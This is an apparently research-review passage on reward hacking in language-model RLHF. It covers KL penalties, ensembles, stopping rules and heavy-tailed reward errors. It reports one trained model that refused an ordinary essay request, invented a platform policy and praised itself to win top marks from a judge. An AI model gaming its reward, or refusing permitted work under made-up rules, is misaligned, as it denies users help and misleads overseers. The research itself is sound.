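*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the penalty on newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It graded answers to about 164,000 training examples from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller judges to predict its grades. The judge in the penalty experiment was trained from Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, and gave its grade without reasoning first. It agreed closely with the gold judge on held-out answers, scoring 88 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement.

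The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B against this judge with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. In every run, the policy showed similar reward hacking, and its performance under the gold judge declined. Liu and colleagues considered this consistent with the 2022 result and left the penalty out of their main experiments.

Their account is probably mistaken where it states that policies earned high rewards from the training judge when the penalty weight was larger than 0.01. "Smaller" would make more sense, because a heavier penalty should make high proxy reward harder to reach. The main finding does not depend on this sentence, since hacking occurred at every weight.

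The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the 2022 one. It compares whole runs at different penalty weights rather than policies at equal KL divergence, so it shows that these penalties failed to halt training in time but does not test whether they raised the frontier. A heavier penalty might have stopped the decline.

A weight of 0.1 is also weaker than it looks because the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores for the same prompt. If that standard deviation is half a point, a weight of 0.1 acts like a coefficient of 0.05 on the original scores. At the exact optimum, a one-point lead would then multiply an answer's relative probability by e²⁰, or almost 500 million. The penalty weakens further as training makes the answers' scores more alike. Coefficients from different experiments are therefore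 comparable only if the rewards have the same scale.

### Where a penalty did help

In some experiments, a KL penalty prevented overoptimization. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 3,000 steps and measured its quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. To imitate disagreement between human labelers, they reversed 25% of the gold model's preferences before training the proxy reward models.

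With these noisy labels and a single reward model, the penalty eliminated overoptimization only at a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced the final gold reward. We would expect this trade-off from the idealized training run, because a penalty strong enough to prevent any decline also limits the gains.

A much smaller penalty was enough when Coste and colleagues combined five reward models. The models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, which determined the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. They tried two cautious ways of combining the scores. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest of the five scores, and uncertainty-weighted optimization takes their average minus a multiple of their variance.

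For example, suppose all five models score a sound answer at 1 and a padded answer at 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. The padded answer has the higher average, 1.5. But its lowest score is 0, and subtracting half its variance of 2 from its average leaves 0.5, so the sound answer scores higher under both cautious methods. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.2, the tilted policy makes the padded answer 12 times as likely as the sound one under the plain average. Under the worst-case score, it makes the sound answer 148 times as likely as the padded one.

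Without a KL penalty, both cautious methods reduced overoptimization in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of only 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. This differs from the 2022 experiment because disagreement between the models gives information about where the proxy is wrong, which KL divergence does not. Training against the plain average of the models trained on noisy labels increased their disagreement about 2.5-fold, which suggests that the policy had found answers that some of them overrated. Under uncertainty-weighted optimization, disagreement rose by only about 20%.

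These results are consistent with the comparison to early stopping. Coste and colleagues mainly compared final gold reward after a fixed number of steps, when an unpenalized policy may already have passed its peak. The small penalty could have worked simply by stopping the policy earlier on a gold reward curve that the ensemble had already improved. Even with an ensemble, policies can still exploit errors that all the models share, as Ono and colleagues note from earlier research.

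He and colleagues applied the penalty only to images that the proxy reward ranked unusually high compared with two other reward models. Penalizing about 10% of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking. They also updated the reference model periodically so that the penalty did not keep pulling an improved policy back to its starting point.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

If a penalty works mainly by stopping training early, a developer could try to choose the stopping point directly. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that provably stops training before true reward declines. The paper studies small decision problems in which an agent moves between states and chooses an action in each.

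A policy in such a problem corresponds to a list of numbers for how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The list gives the coordinates of a point, and each reward function gives the direction in which total reward rises fastest. The achievable points form a polytope, a flat-faced solid that may have many dimensions.

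If the directions of proxy and true reward differ by less than 90 degrees, an optimizer that starts inside the polytope and moves in the proxy's direction at first raises both rewards. Eventually it reaches a face and cannot continue straight, so it moves along the face in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest. This new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the direction of true reward, in which case true reward starts to fall. Each further face turns the path farther from the proxy's direction, which makes a decline more likely.

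The stopping rule requires an upper bound, θ, on the angle between proxy and true reward. The developer stops before the first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R‖

Here ‖R‖ is the gain per unit of distance when the policy moves directly along the proxy's direction. If a step makes an angle φ with that direction, its gain per unit of distance is ‖R‖ · cos φ, so the rule stops training once φ exceeds 90° − θ. The true reward's direction is within θ of the proxy's, so a step cannot lower the true reward as long as φ + θ is at most 90°.

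If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when proxy reward is rising at less than half its maximum rate. A face that turns the path by 50 degrees leaves the rate at 64% of the maximum, so training continues. True reward still rises slightly even in the worst case, where its direction is 80 degrees from the path. A face that turns the path by 70 degrees reduces the rate to 34%, so training stops. This prevents a fall in true reward if its direction is 30 degrees on the far side of the proxy, because the new path would have been 100 degrees from it. But if its direction is 30 degrees on the near side, the new path would have been only 40 degrees from it, and stopping gives up a substantial gain.

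Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grid worlds, branching trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. They varied the strength of optimization partly through a bonus for randomness, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a policy that chooses every action equally often. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule. It never declined when they used the rule, but they lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

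The guarantee depends on θ, the supplied bound on the angle. If the real angle is larger than θ, true reward can, in the worst case, fall as far as it would with no stopping rule. If θ is too large, training stops sooner than necessary, but true reward still does not fall. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert evaluations of true reward.

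Applying the rule to a language model would be much harder. Each state would be the text written so far, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. The developer would have to estimate the policy's movement from samples, which Karwowski and colleagues expect to take a lot of computation and give noisy results. KL divergence can't replace this estimate, because the proof uses the distance between visit frequencies and relies on total reward being linear in them.

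### What a developer must know to stop

To stop at the right point, a developer needs information about true utility that the proxy reward does not contain. Even the formulas fitted to the 2022 curves cannot predict the peak until someone has measured gold reward to fit their constants.

Periodic evaluations can provide this information. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a scheduler for platforms that run many customers' training jobs. The scheduler stops a run when its scores on separate evaluations indicate overoptimization. In a simulation with both healthy and reward-hacking runs, 98% of the runs it flagged were reward hacking, and it mistakenly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs. Simpler rules based on a fixed fraction of training or a plateau in the training loss either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught only about half as many reward-hacking runs.

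A detector of unusual outputs can also help decide when to stop training. In experiments on Llama 2 7B in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping when such a detector indicated reward hacking gave better results, as judged by GPT-4, than training with a KL penalty. The penalty prevented some hacking, but it also limited how much the policy could improve by restricting how far it could move.

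Evaluations must be large enough to distinguish a real decline from chance variation. Suppose the policy's answers beat a fixed set of rival answers 60% of the time at one checkpoint and 57% at the next. With independent samples, each checkpoint needs about 2,200 judged answers for this difference to reach two standard errors. Developers can recognize a peak only after the policy has passed it, so they must keep earlier checkpoints to return to.

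The evaluator must also be harder to exploit than the reward model. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge that reasoned before grading, the gold judge's scores kept rising, so a stopping rule based on those scores would have let training continue. By step 1,100, the model had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, it declined, invented a platform policy forbidding such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave this answer 9 out of 9. Rewriting the judge's instructions to target this strategy did not help. The team discovered the strategy by reading the answers, and the model used it consistently across the 100 examples they inspected.

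## How heavy-tailed reward errors defeat a KL limit

A KL limit restrains training because very high rewards are normally so rare that a policy must diverge far from the reference model to make them common. When extreme rewards are less rare, the limit can fail completely. Some policies then have an enormous average proxy reward at a KL divergence close to zero, and no penalty coefficient or KL budget rules them out.

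In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL limit can fail for language models when reward errors are heavy-tailed. The proxy reward is the sum of true utility V and error X, and the outcome depends on how often the reference policy's answers have extreme values of each.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > x) of exceeding a high value x. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive s, e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases. This means its tail shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential. All other distributions are light-tailed.

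A Gaussian is light-tailed because its tail shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2σ²). The table compares a Gaussian with a power law, which is heavy-tailed. The power law has P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1, and both distributions have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Chance of a higher value, power law | Chance of a higher value, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 3.5 million |
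| 10 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 10²³ |
| 20 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 4 × 10⁸⁸ |

Doubling x always divides the power law's tail probability by eight. Under the Gaussian, each doubling shrinks the tail probability by a far larger factor than the one before.

### A large reward at almost no KL cost

Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily large mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. They construct it by choosing a high threshold t and a constant c, then raising the total probability of values above t to c/t. To do this, they multiply the probability of every value above t by the same factor and scale down the probabilities of values below t so that the total remains one.

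Suppose the reference policy's proxy rewards follow the power law above, and let c = 10. Rewards above t average 1.5t, so the construction adds about 10/t × 1.5t = 15 to the mean for any threshold t.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15.0 | 0.15 |
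| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 15.0 | 0.0003 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 15.0 | 0.0000004 |

With Gaussian rewards of the same variance, a gain of 15 would require at least 150 nats.

The KL divergence falls because the extreme answers remain rare even after becoming much more likely. With a threshold of 10⁶, the new policy makes them 10¹³ times more likely but still gives them only once in 100,000 answers. The natural logarithm of 10¹³ is about 30, so they add about 30/100,000, or 0.0003 nats, to the divergence.

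The general proof follows the same arithmetic. Set the original mean to zero and write q for the original chance of exceeding t. The construction moves a probability of c/t − q from values that average less than zero to values above t, so the mean rises by more than c − tq. Because the original mean is finite, tq shrinks to zero as t grows, which leaves a gain of at least c. The KL divergence is

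(c/t) · log[(c/t)/q] + (1 − c/t) · log[(1 − c/t)/(1 − q)]

The second term goes to zero as t grows, and the first is at most (c/t) · log(1/q) once t exceeds c. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the first term also goes to zero. With an exponential tail, log(1/q) grows in proportion to t, and the KL divergence approaches a constant. With a Gaussian tail, log(1/q) grows in proportion to t², so getting the same gain from rarer answers requires a larger KL divergence.

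Raising the penalty coefficient does not help. At a threshold of 10⁶, even a coefficient of 10,000 would give a penalty of only about 3 against the gain of 15, and a higher threshold would shrink the penalty further. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum. The formula for the tilted policy also fails to define a policy, because its normalizing constant Z is infinite.

This can happen even when rewards don't follow a power law. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the much thinner tail P(X > x) = exp(−x^θ), where θ is between 0 and 1. A selector receives n independent draws. It picks the largest with probability proportional to 1/log n, and otherwise picks one at random. As n grows, the average selected value rises without limit, while the mutual information, a KL-based measure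 of how strongly the choice depends on the values, stays bounded.

A policy can do the same by using best-of-n only occasionally. Suppose θ is 0.5 and the policy uses best-of-n for a fraction 1/log n of its answers and draws the rest directly from the reference policy. Its KL divergence never exceeds 1 nat, but its average reward rises by about 8 for n = 1,000, 15 for n = 1 million and 29 for n = 10¹². With an exponential tail of mean 1, the increase would always be less than 1.

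Ordinary best-of-n is less vulnerable to heavy-tailed reward errors. Zhang and colleagues prove that with these tails its reward gain grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), so fixing n limits the gain. They also show that limiting Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily than KL divergence does, caps the gain for every policy.

Researchers in risk management met the same problem earlier. They often judge a decision by its expected loss under the worst model within a fixed relative entropy (another name for KL divergence) of a reference model. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, found this approach inadequate even for moderately heavy-tailed reference models such as the lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is Gaussian. With such reference models, even a tiny divergence can allow an arbitrarily large expected loss.

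### From reward distributions to language models

When true utility is light-tailed, Theorem 2 rules out a matching gain in utility for a policy that gains proxy reward this way. If the KL divergence is bounded, average utility is bounded too, and as the divergence goes to zero, average utility approaches the reference policy's level.

The inequality behind the square-root limit on reward also applies to utility. For any positive s, it caps the gain in average utility at KL/s plus a second term that depends on the reference policy's utilities. If utility has a light tail, this second term is finite for small s and shrinks to zero as s does. Choosing a small enough s, and then a small enough KL divergence, therefore makes the limit as small as desired. If utility is Gaussian, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats from the reference policy can change average utility by at most 0.024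 standard deviations.

The definition of a heavy tail concerns only high values, so ruling out a fall in utility also requires a light lower tail. If the reference policy's answers included rare disasters whose harm was heavy-tailed, the construction in Theorem 1 could make average harm arbitrarily large with almost no KL divergence.

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which write one token at a time. Kwa and colleagues rely on two features of RLHF: adding a given token to a text always gives the same longer text, and the reward depends only on the finished answer. They raise the probability of every answer with a reward above t by one common factor and lower the probability of every other answer by a second common factor. Answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the original and new policies' answers equals the divergence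 between their reward distributions, which is tiny by Theorem 1.

A token-by-token policy can reproduce this distribution exactly by choosing each token with the probability that the distribution assigns to it, given the text so far. The KL divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, so a per-token penalty does not exclude the policy either. However, the theorem allows any assignment of probabilities to tokens, so it does not show that a network of a given size could represent the policy.

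Corollary 1 combines the results for the case where true utility is light-tailed and errors make proxy reward heavy-tailed. In that case, there is a sequence of policies whose average proxy reward goes to infinity while their KL divergence from the reference policy goes to zero. Their true utility approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The corollary holds regardless of how error and utility are related.

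### When optimizing the proxy still works

Theorem 4 of the same paper is a positive result. If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the optimal penalized policy grows without limit as the penalty coefficient β falls to zero. The formal statement omits the independence condition, but the paper's discussion includes it.

The result is easy to see when V and X are independent under the reference policy. The tilted policy's factors for utility and error, exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), then act separately, so utility changes exactly as it would if the policy were optimizing utility alone. The error factor adds KL divergence without changing utility. For example, if V and X are both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and β = 0.1, average utility and average error each rise by 10. The policy's KL divergence from the reference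 is 100 nats, half of it due to error.

The theorem also requires somewhat lighter tails than its wording suggests. A proxy reward with an exactly exponential tail is light-tailed by the definition above, but the penalized objective has no optimum when β is too small. Tails that shrink faster than every exponential, such as a Gaussian's, avoid this problem.

Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with random sampling from the reference policy, keeping only answers whose proxy reward is at least t. Both assume that error and utility are independent. Theorem 6 also assumes that utility has a finite mean and no upper limit, and that the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of an error above t as t grows, which is true of Gaussian errors. Under these assumptions, average utility rises without limit as t increases.

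Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors and assumes that the error is subexponential, which is a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. When the sum of two independent subexponential errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Utility's tail must also be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. Under these conditions, average utility returns to the reference policy's level as the threshold t rises.

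The following figures, calculated for standard Gaussian utility, compare the power-law error above with a Gaussian error of the same mean and variance.

| Minimum proxy reward | Average utility, power-law error | Average utility, Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 571 |

At a threshold of 3, the heavy-tailed error does no visible harm. At a threshold of 1,000, an answer with utility 2 needs an error of at least 998 to pass, while an answer with utility −2 needs at least 1,002. Under the power law, the probabilities of clearing these two cutoffs are almost equal, so selection barely favors the better answer.

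*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas, 2023), a forum post that preceded the paper, explains the difference by comparing how error and utility can combine to give a high total. Suppose they must add up to 10. If both have densities proportional to e^(−x²/2), an equal split has a density proportional to e⁻²⁵, while reaching 10 through one component alone has a density proportional to e⁻⁵⁰, so the equal split is far more likely. If the densities are instead proportional to e^(−√x), an equal split gives e^(−4.5) and a single large component gives e^(−3.2). High totals then usually come almost entirely from error or almost entirely from utility. If error has even a modestly heavier tail than utility, nearly all sufficiently high totals come from error.

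Kwa and colleagues tested these predictions with best-of-n on simulated rewards, for n up to 65,536. They gave utility a standard deviation of 2 and, in most cases, gave the error a standard deviation of 1, so that proxy reward and utility had a correlation of about 0.9. With Gaussian errors, average utility kept rising as n increased. They paired three heavy-tailed errors with two utility distributions. In five of these six cases, utility rose at first, then began to fall when n reached roughly 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked at a much larger n. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, utility never rose significantly above zero.

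Relying on independence is a serious limitation, because seemingly reasonable weaker conditions are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the proxy is correct on average at every level of utility. Utility is standard Gaussian, and the error has a variance of 4 when utility is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. If the error had a variance of 4 everywhere, strong selection would raise utility without limit. Removing the error from the best answers prevents this, because almost all the highest proxy rewards then come from mediocre answers with large errors. The paper gives the limiting average utility as 0, but it is actually 1, because selection still favours the best answers in the mediocre range. The paper's conclusion that utility stops growing is still correct.

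### Would training find these policies?

The theorems on heavy tails prove that there is a policy with high proxy reward, little KL divergence and no improvement, but training may not reach it. Reinforcement learning normally reinforces only answers that the policy writes during training. Ziegler and colleagues' training runs used two million answers. If the reference policy's rewards followed the power law above, the highest reward among that many of its answers would typically be between 100 and 300, and the chance that any of them had a reward above 10⁶ would be about one in 500 billion.

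Training could still reach such rewards gradually if the same behavior produced both modest and extreme errors. A policy might learn that repeating a phrase raises its reward slightly, then repeat it more often, until even longer repetitions become likely enough to be sampled. Developers could often notice this, because a reward thousands of times higher than usual stands out in a training log. A finished policy is harder to check by reading its answers. If one answer in 100,000 is extreme, someone who reads 10,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing one.

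Kwa and colleagues accept that training won't necessarily produce these policies. They think that with a fixed penalty coefficient, proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow without limit, which could allow true utility to grow too. But they argue that several common attempts to control optimization would make the failure more likely.

One such attempt stops rewarding a policy once its average proxy reward is high enough, but still penalizes its KL divergence. After the policy reaches that level, it can improve its objective only by reducing the divergence. If the reward is heavy-tailed, the policy can keep reducing the divergence almost indefinitely by making its highest-scoring answers rarer and their scores even higher. Theorem 2 then implies that its true utility returns to the reference policy's level.

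A cap or target on KL divergence raises a similar problem. Theorem 2 shows that under such a cap, average utility is limited but average proxy reward is not. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its answers and the frequency and severity of its hacks. With the divergence fixed, it can make the hacks more severe only by making them rarer or by giving up quality. Once proxy reward is high, giving up quality reduces it much less than making the hacks rarer does.

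Suppose, for example, that the KL limit is 0.5 nats and utility is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The policy uses 0.15 nats to get a 1% chance of a reward above 1,000, which adds 15 to proxy reward, and the other 0.35 nats to improve quality, which adds 0.84. Moving 0.1 nats from quality to severity lowers quality's contribution by 0.13 but raises hacking's contribution from 15 to about 420. Small training steps that follow proxy reward would therefore tend to gradually remove the gain in quality.

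This argument is persuasive about the direction of training, but it is not a proof. A policy could also use 0.4997 nats to improve quality and only 0.0003 to hack the reward, and still gain 15 in proxy reward from the hacks. Kwa and colleagues say only that they think utility would probably end up near the reference policy's level.

They also tested a KL target in a deliberately extreme case. They used PPO to train Pythia 1B, a small open language model, and treated a reward model's score as true utility. The proxy reward was this score plus a heavy-tailed error based on how many times an answer contained "the". A controller adjusted the penalty to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat more than usual. Later, its answers were full of the word, and the proxy reward exceeded 10⁹.

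The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find and exploit a heavy-tailed error despite a KL target. But the trained model does not closely match the policies in the theorems, because its typical answers changed. The controller may have reacted too slowly. A controller like the one in Ziegler and colleagues' work, which raises the coefficient by at most 2% per adjustment, would need more than 1,000 adjustments to raise it a billionfold.

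### Bounded rewards

A bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed, so the theorems do not apply to it. Strictly speaking, this excludes every language model with a limited answer length, because finitely many possible answers can produce only finitely many rewards. Kwa and colleagues respond that a reward is heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

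Capping the reward restores the protection of a KL limit only if the cap is fairly close to ordinary rewards. If a developer caps the power-law reward at 1,000, a policy can still raise its average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, by reaching the cap 1% of the time. With a cap of 10, the same construction raises the average reward by only about 0.4 at the same KL divergence.

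A low cap can also make the reward less accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose financial returns are heavy-tailed. If the developer clips its reward, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Clipping does less harm when the extreme values are mostly errors. The reward models the team tested appeared to be light-tailed, so the danger they describe applies more to future sources of reward than to these models.

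### Useless or harmful optimization

Corollary 1 describes a policy that is no better than the reference policy. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that this is not obviously a catastrophe, and worried that an AI company might take the result as reassurance that even the worst case does no harm. The post's authors replied that the word "catastrophic" echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine-learning model completely loses one skill when it trains on another. They also argued that returning to the starting point can be serious, because if alignment training adds no utility, the trained model is no better aligned than the model it started from.

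Because the authors assume that error is independent of utility, average utility cannot fall below its starting level. Among answers whose utility and error add up to at least t, those with higher utility need less error to reach t, so selection can only favour high utility or have no effect. Another commenter found the assumption implausible because proxies often fail in particular kinds of situation. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial faces. The authors agreed that independence was a strong assumption and said they had wanted to show that optimization can fail even when error and utility are independent.

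In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how a measure correlates with the true goal among the options that score highest on the measure. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation falls to about zero, making further selection useless, and strong when it becomes negative, making further selection harmful. With independent errors, the outcome depends on how heavy the tails are.

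| True goal | Error | Effect of increasingly strict selection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | The goal keeps rising, although the correlation slowly falls to zero |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its starting level |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | The correlation eventually becomes negative |
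| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The measure remains an excellent guide |

In this table, selection is harmful if the goal falls from its peak, even if it stays above its starting level. The decline can begin early. For a bounded goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no more strictly than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of options, where ρ is the original correlation between measure and goal. At a correlation of 0.99, that limit is the top 14%, roughly as strict as best-of-7. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't apply universally. In one of their examples with two power laws, the decline began only at about the top one in four million.

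When errors depend on the goal, the goal can fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this with an example in which the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, so simple checks of the measure's accuracy would show no difference between good and bad options. The only difference is in the tail, which is slightly heavier for worse options. For an option at the top of the goal's range, the chance of an error above x shrinks like x^(−4), while for one 9 points below it shrinks like x^(−3.1). The worse option is about 8,000 times rarer to begin with, but errors above a million are about 250,000 times more likely for it, ignoring constant factors, so it dominates among options with such errors. As selection gets stricter, it favours still worse options.

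El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually change what its user wants. The measure used to score algorithms underestimated how addictive the content was, but its correlation with the true goal was still 0.8. Of 100,000 randomly generated algorithms, the one that scored highest on the measure achieved only 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm. The errors appeared to be heavy-tailed. They describe this simple model as suggestive, not as strong evidence about real systems.

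When the error depends on the goal, a lighter tail can make the outcome worse. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study a goal that is always positive and a power-law error that tends to be large when the goal is small. As the threshold for selection on the measure rises, the average goal approaches zero, the bottom of its range. At a high threshold m, the average is approximately (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. At a threshold of 100η, it is about 1 in 10,000 when b is 3 and about 1 in 100 million when b is 5. With a lighter tail, an error large enough to pass the threshold is likely only when the goal is even closer to zero.

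## Whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit cannot prevent overoptimization when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so its usefulness depends partly on whether trained reward models have such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails, and later measurements broadly agree. Optimizing against reward models still causes overoptimization, so it must usually have another cause.

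### The 2024 measurements

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling. The Llama sample matters more, because the theorems concern the reference policy's answers and a chat model is a far more realistic reference policy than a random token generator.

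They judged the tails with two tools. One, the quantile–quantile (Q-Q) plot, compares a sample with a candidate distribution by pairing the lowest score with the lowest value expected from the candidate in a sample of that size, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. The points form a straight line if the candidate fits and bend upwards at the right if the top scores are more extreme than expected. When the candidate is an exponential distribution, the curve keeps getting steeper for a heavy tail and flattens for a tail lighter than exponential.

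The Hill estimator uses only the k highest scores and compares each with the next score down, x₍ₖ₊₁₎:

H = (1/k) · Σ log(xᵢ / x₍ₖ₊₁₎)

For a power law with P(X > x) = x⁻³, H is about 1/3 for any k. For a standard Gaussian, H falls from about 0.29 for the top 10% to 0.13 for the top 1% and 0.08 for the top 0.1%. A plot of H against k that settles at a positive value therefore suggests a power law.

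| Reward model and text | Gaussian Q-Q plot | Exponential Q-Q plot | Hill estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, random tokens | Roughly straight | Not reported | Not reported |
| Starling 7B, random tokens | Heavier than Gaussian | Fits a light or a heavy tail, with one outlier | Near 0.20 over part of the range, unstable elsewhere |
| Starling 7B, Llama's text | Roughly straight | Bends downwards | Never settles |

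Kwa and colleagues concluded that Starling's rewards for Llama's text are probably light-tailed and that the evidence for random tokens is ambiguous. The exponential plot is better evidence than the Hill estimator, which can miss heavy tails that are thinner than a power law, such as exp(−√x). A KL limit also fails for these tails. The Hill estimate also depends on the zero point of the reward model's scores, which is arbitrary.

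### A search for extreme scores

A sample of 16,000 answers reveals little about events much rarer than one in 16,000. In the earlier power-law example, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats relied on answers that the reference policy gives once in a billion times. So Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring text directly, using an automated method that repeatedly swaps in tokens that raise Starling's score.

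The sequence they analysed scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's text. Llama gave it a log-probability of −1,339.7. For a policy that used this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama,

KL ≈ 0.01 × (1,339.7 + log 0.01) = 13.35 nats

gain = 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33) = 0.026

The paper prints a minus sign instead of a plus in both calculations, but its results are correct. If rewards were Gaussian, the same KL divergence would allow a gain of about 5.2 standard deviations, so this sequence is a very inefficient way to raise reward. A policy limited to 0.15 nats could use the sequence only about once in 9,000 answers. At that rate, the sequence would have to score more than 130,000 points above the average to raise the average reward by 15.

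Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search was incomplete, and it selected for high reward regardless of probability. The sequence required about 10 nats of KL divergence per token, almost as much as tokens drawn at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000. A search that also favoured probable text would be a better test, because a KL limit is most vulnerable to answers with extreme scores and moderate probability.

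### What light-tailed scores leave open

These measurements are of total reward, which is the sum of utility and error. Total reward can be light-tailed even if utility and error are both heavy-tailed, provided that they cancel. Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual, but it could happen if a few answers are disastrous. If an answer has a true utility of −1,000 and the reward model gives it an ordinary score, the error is about +1,000, but a plot of the scores won't show it.

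A heavy tail may also begin beyond the range of the sample. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that no best-of-n curve from a finite pool of answers can rule out a later decline. If a tiny fraction of answers receives independent power-law errors, those answers eventually supply nearly all the highest scores, and bounded utility returns to its starting level. If that fraction is one in a million, a sample of 16,000 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing any of them.

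But a heavy tail may not matter in practice. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, errors drawn from a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is technically heavy-tailed, did no visible harm up to n = 512. With six or fewer degrees of freedom, true utility rose and then fell within that range.

### Newer reward models

The clearest recent measurement comes from *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026). The study used the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 reward model, to score 5,000 completions of each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. A Gaussian tail fitted the top 20% of scores closely, with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999, although the rest of each distribution was irregular. Nine other partial solutions showed the same pattern. Like the 2024 study, this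 one measured total reward and used samples too small to show very rare events.

Zhang and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues for heavy-tailed reward-model scores, but Kwa and colleagues found no evidence of heavy tails in the scores of realistic text.

The term "heavy tail" also has a different meaning in some recent work. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, scale every reward to lie between 0 and 1 and describe the gap between a score and the maximum by

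P(gap ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ)

They call the tail heavy when κ is large, meaning many answers score close to the maximum. With κ = 2, one answer in 10 scores within 0.01 of the maximum, while with κ = 0.5 only one in 10,000 does. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes the standard theory behind this distinction, in which the maximum of many draws behaves differently for light-tailed, heavy-tailed and bounded distributions.

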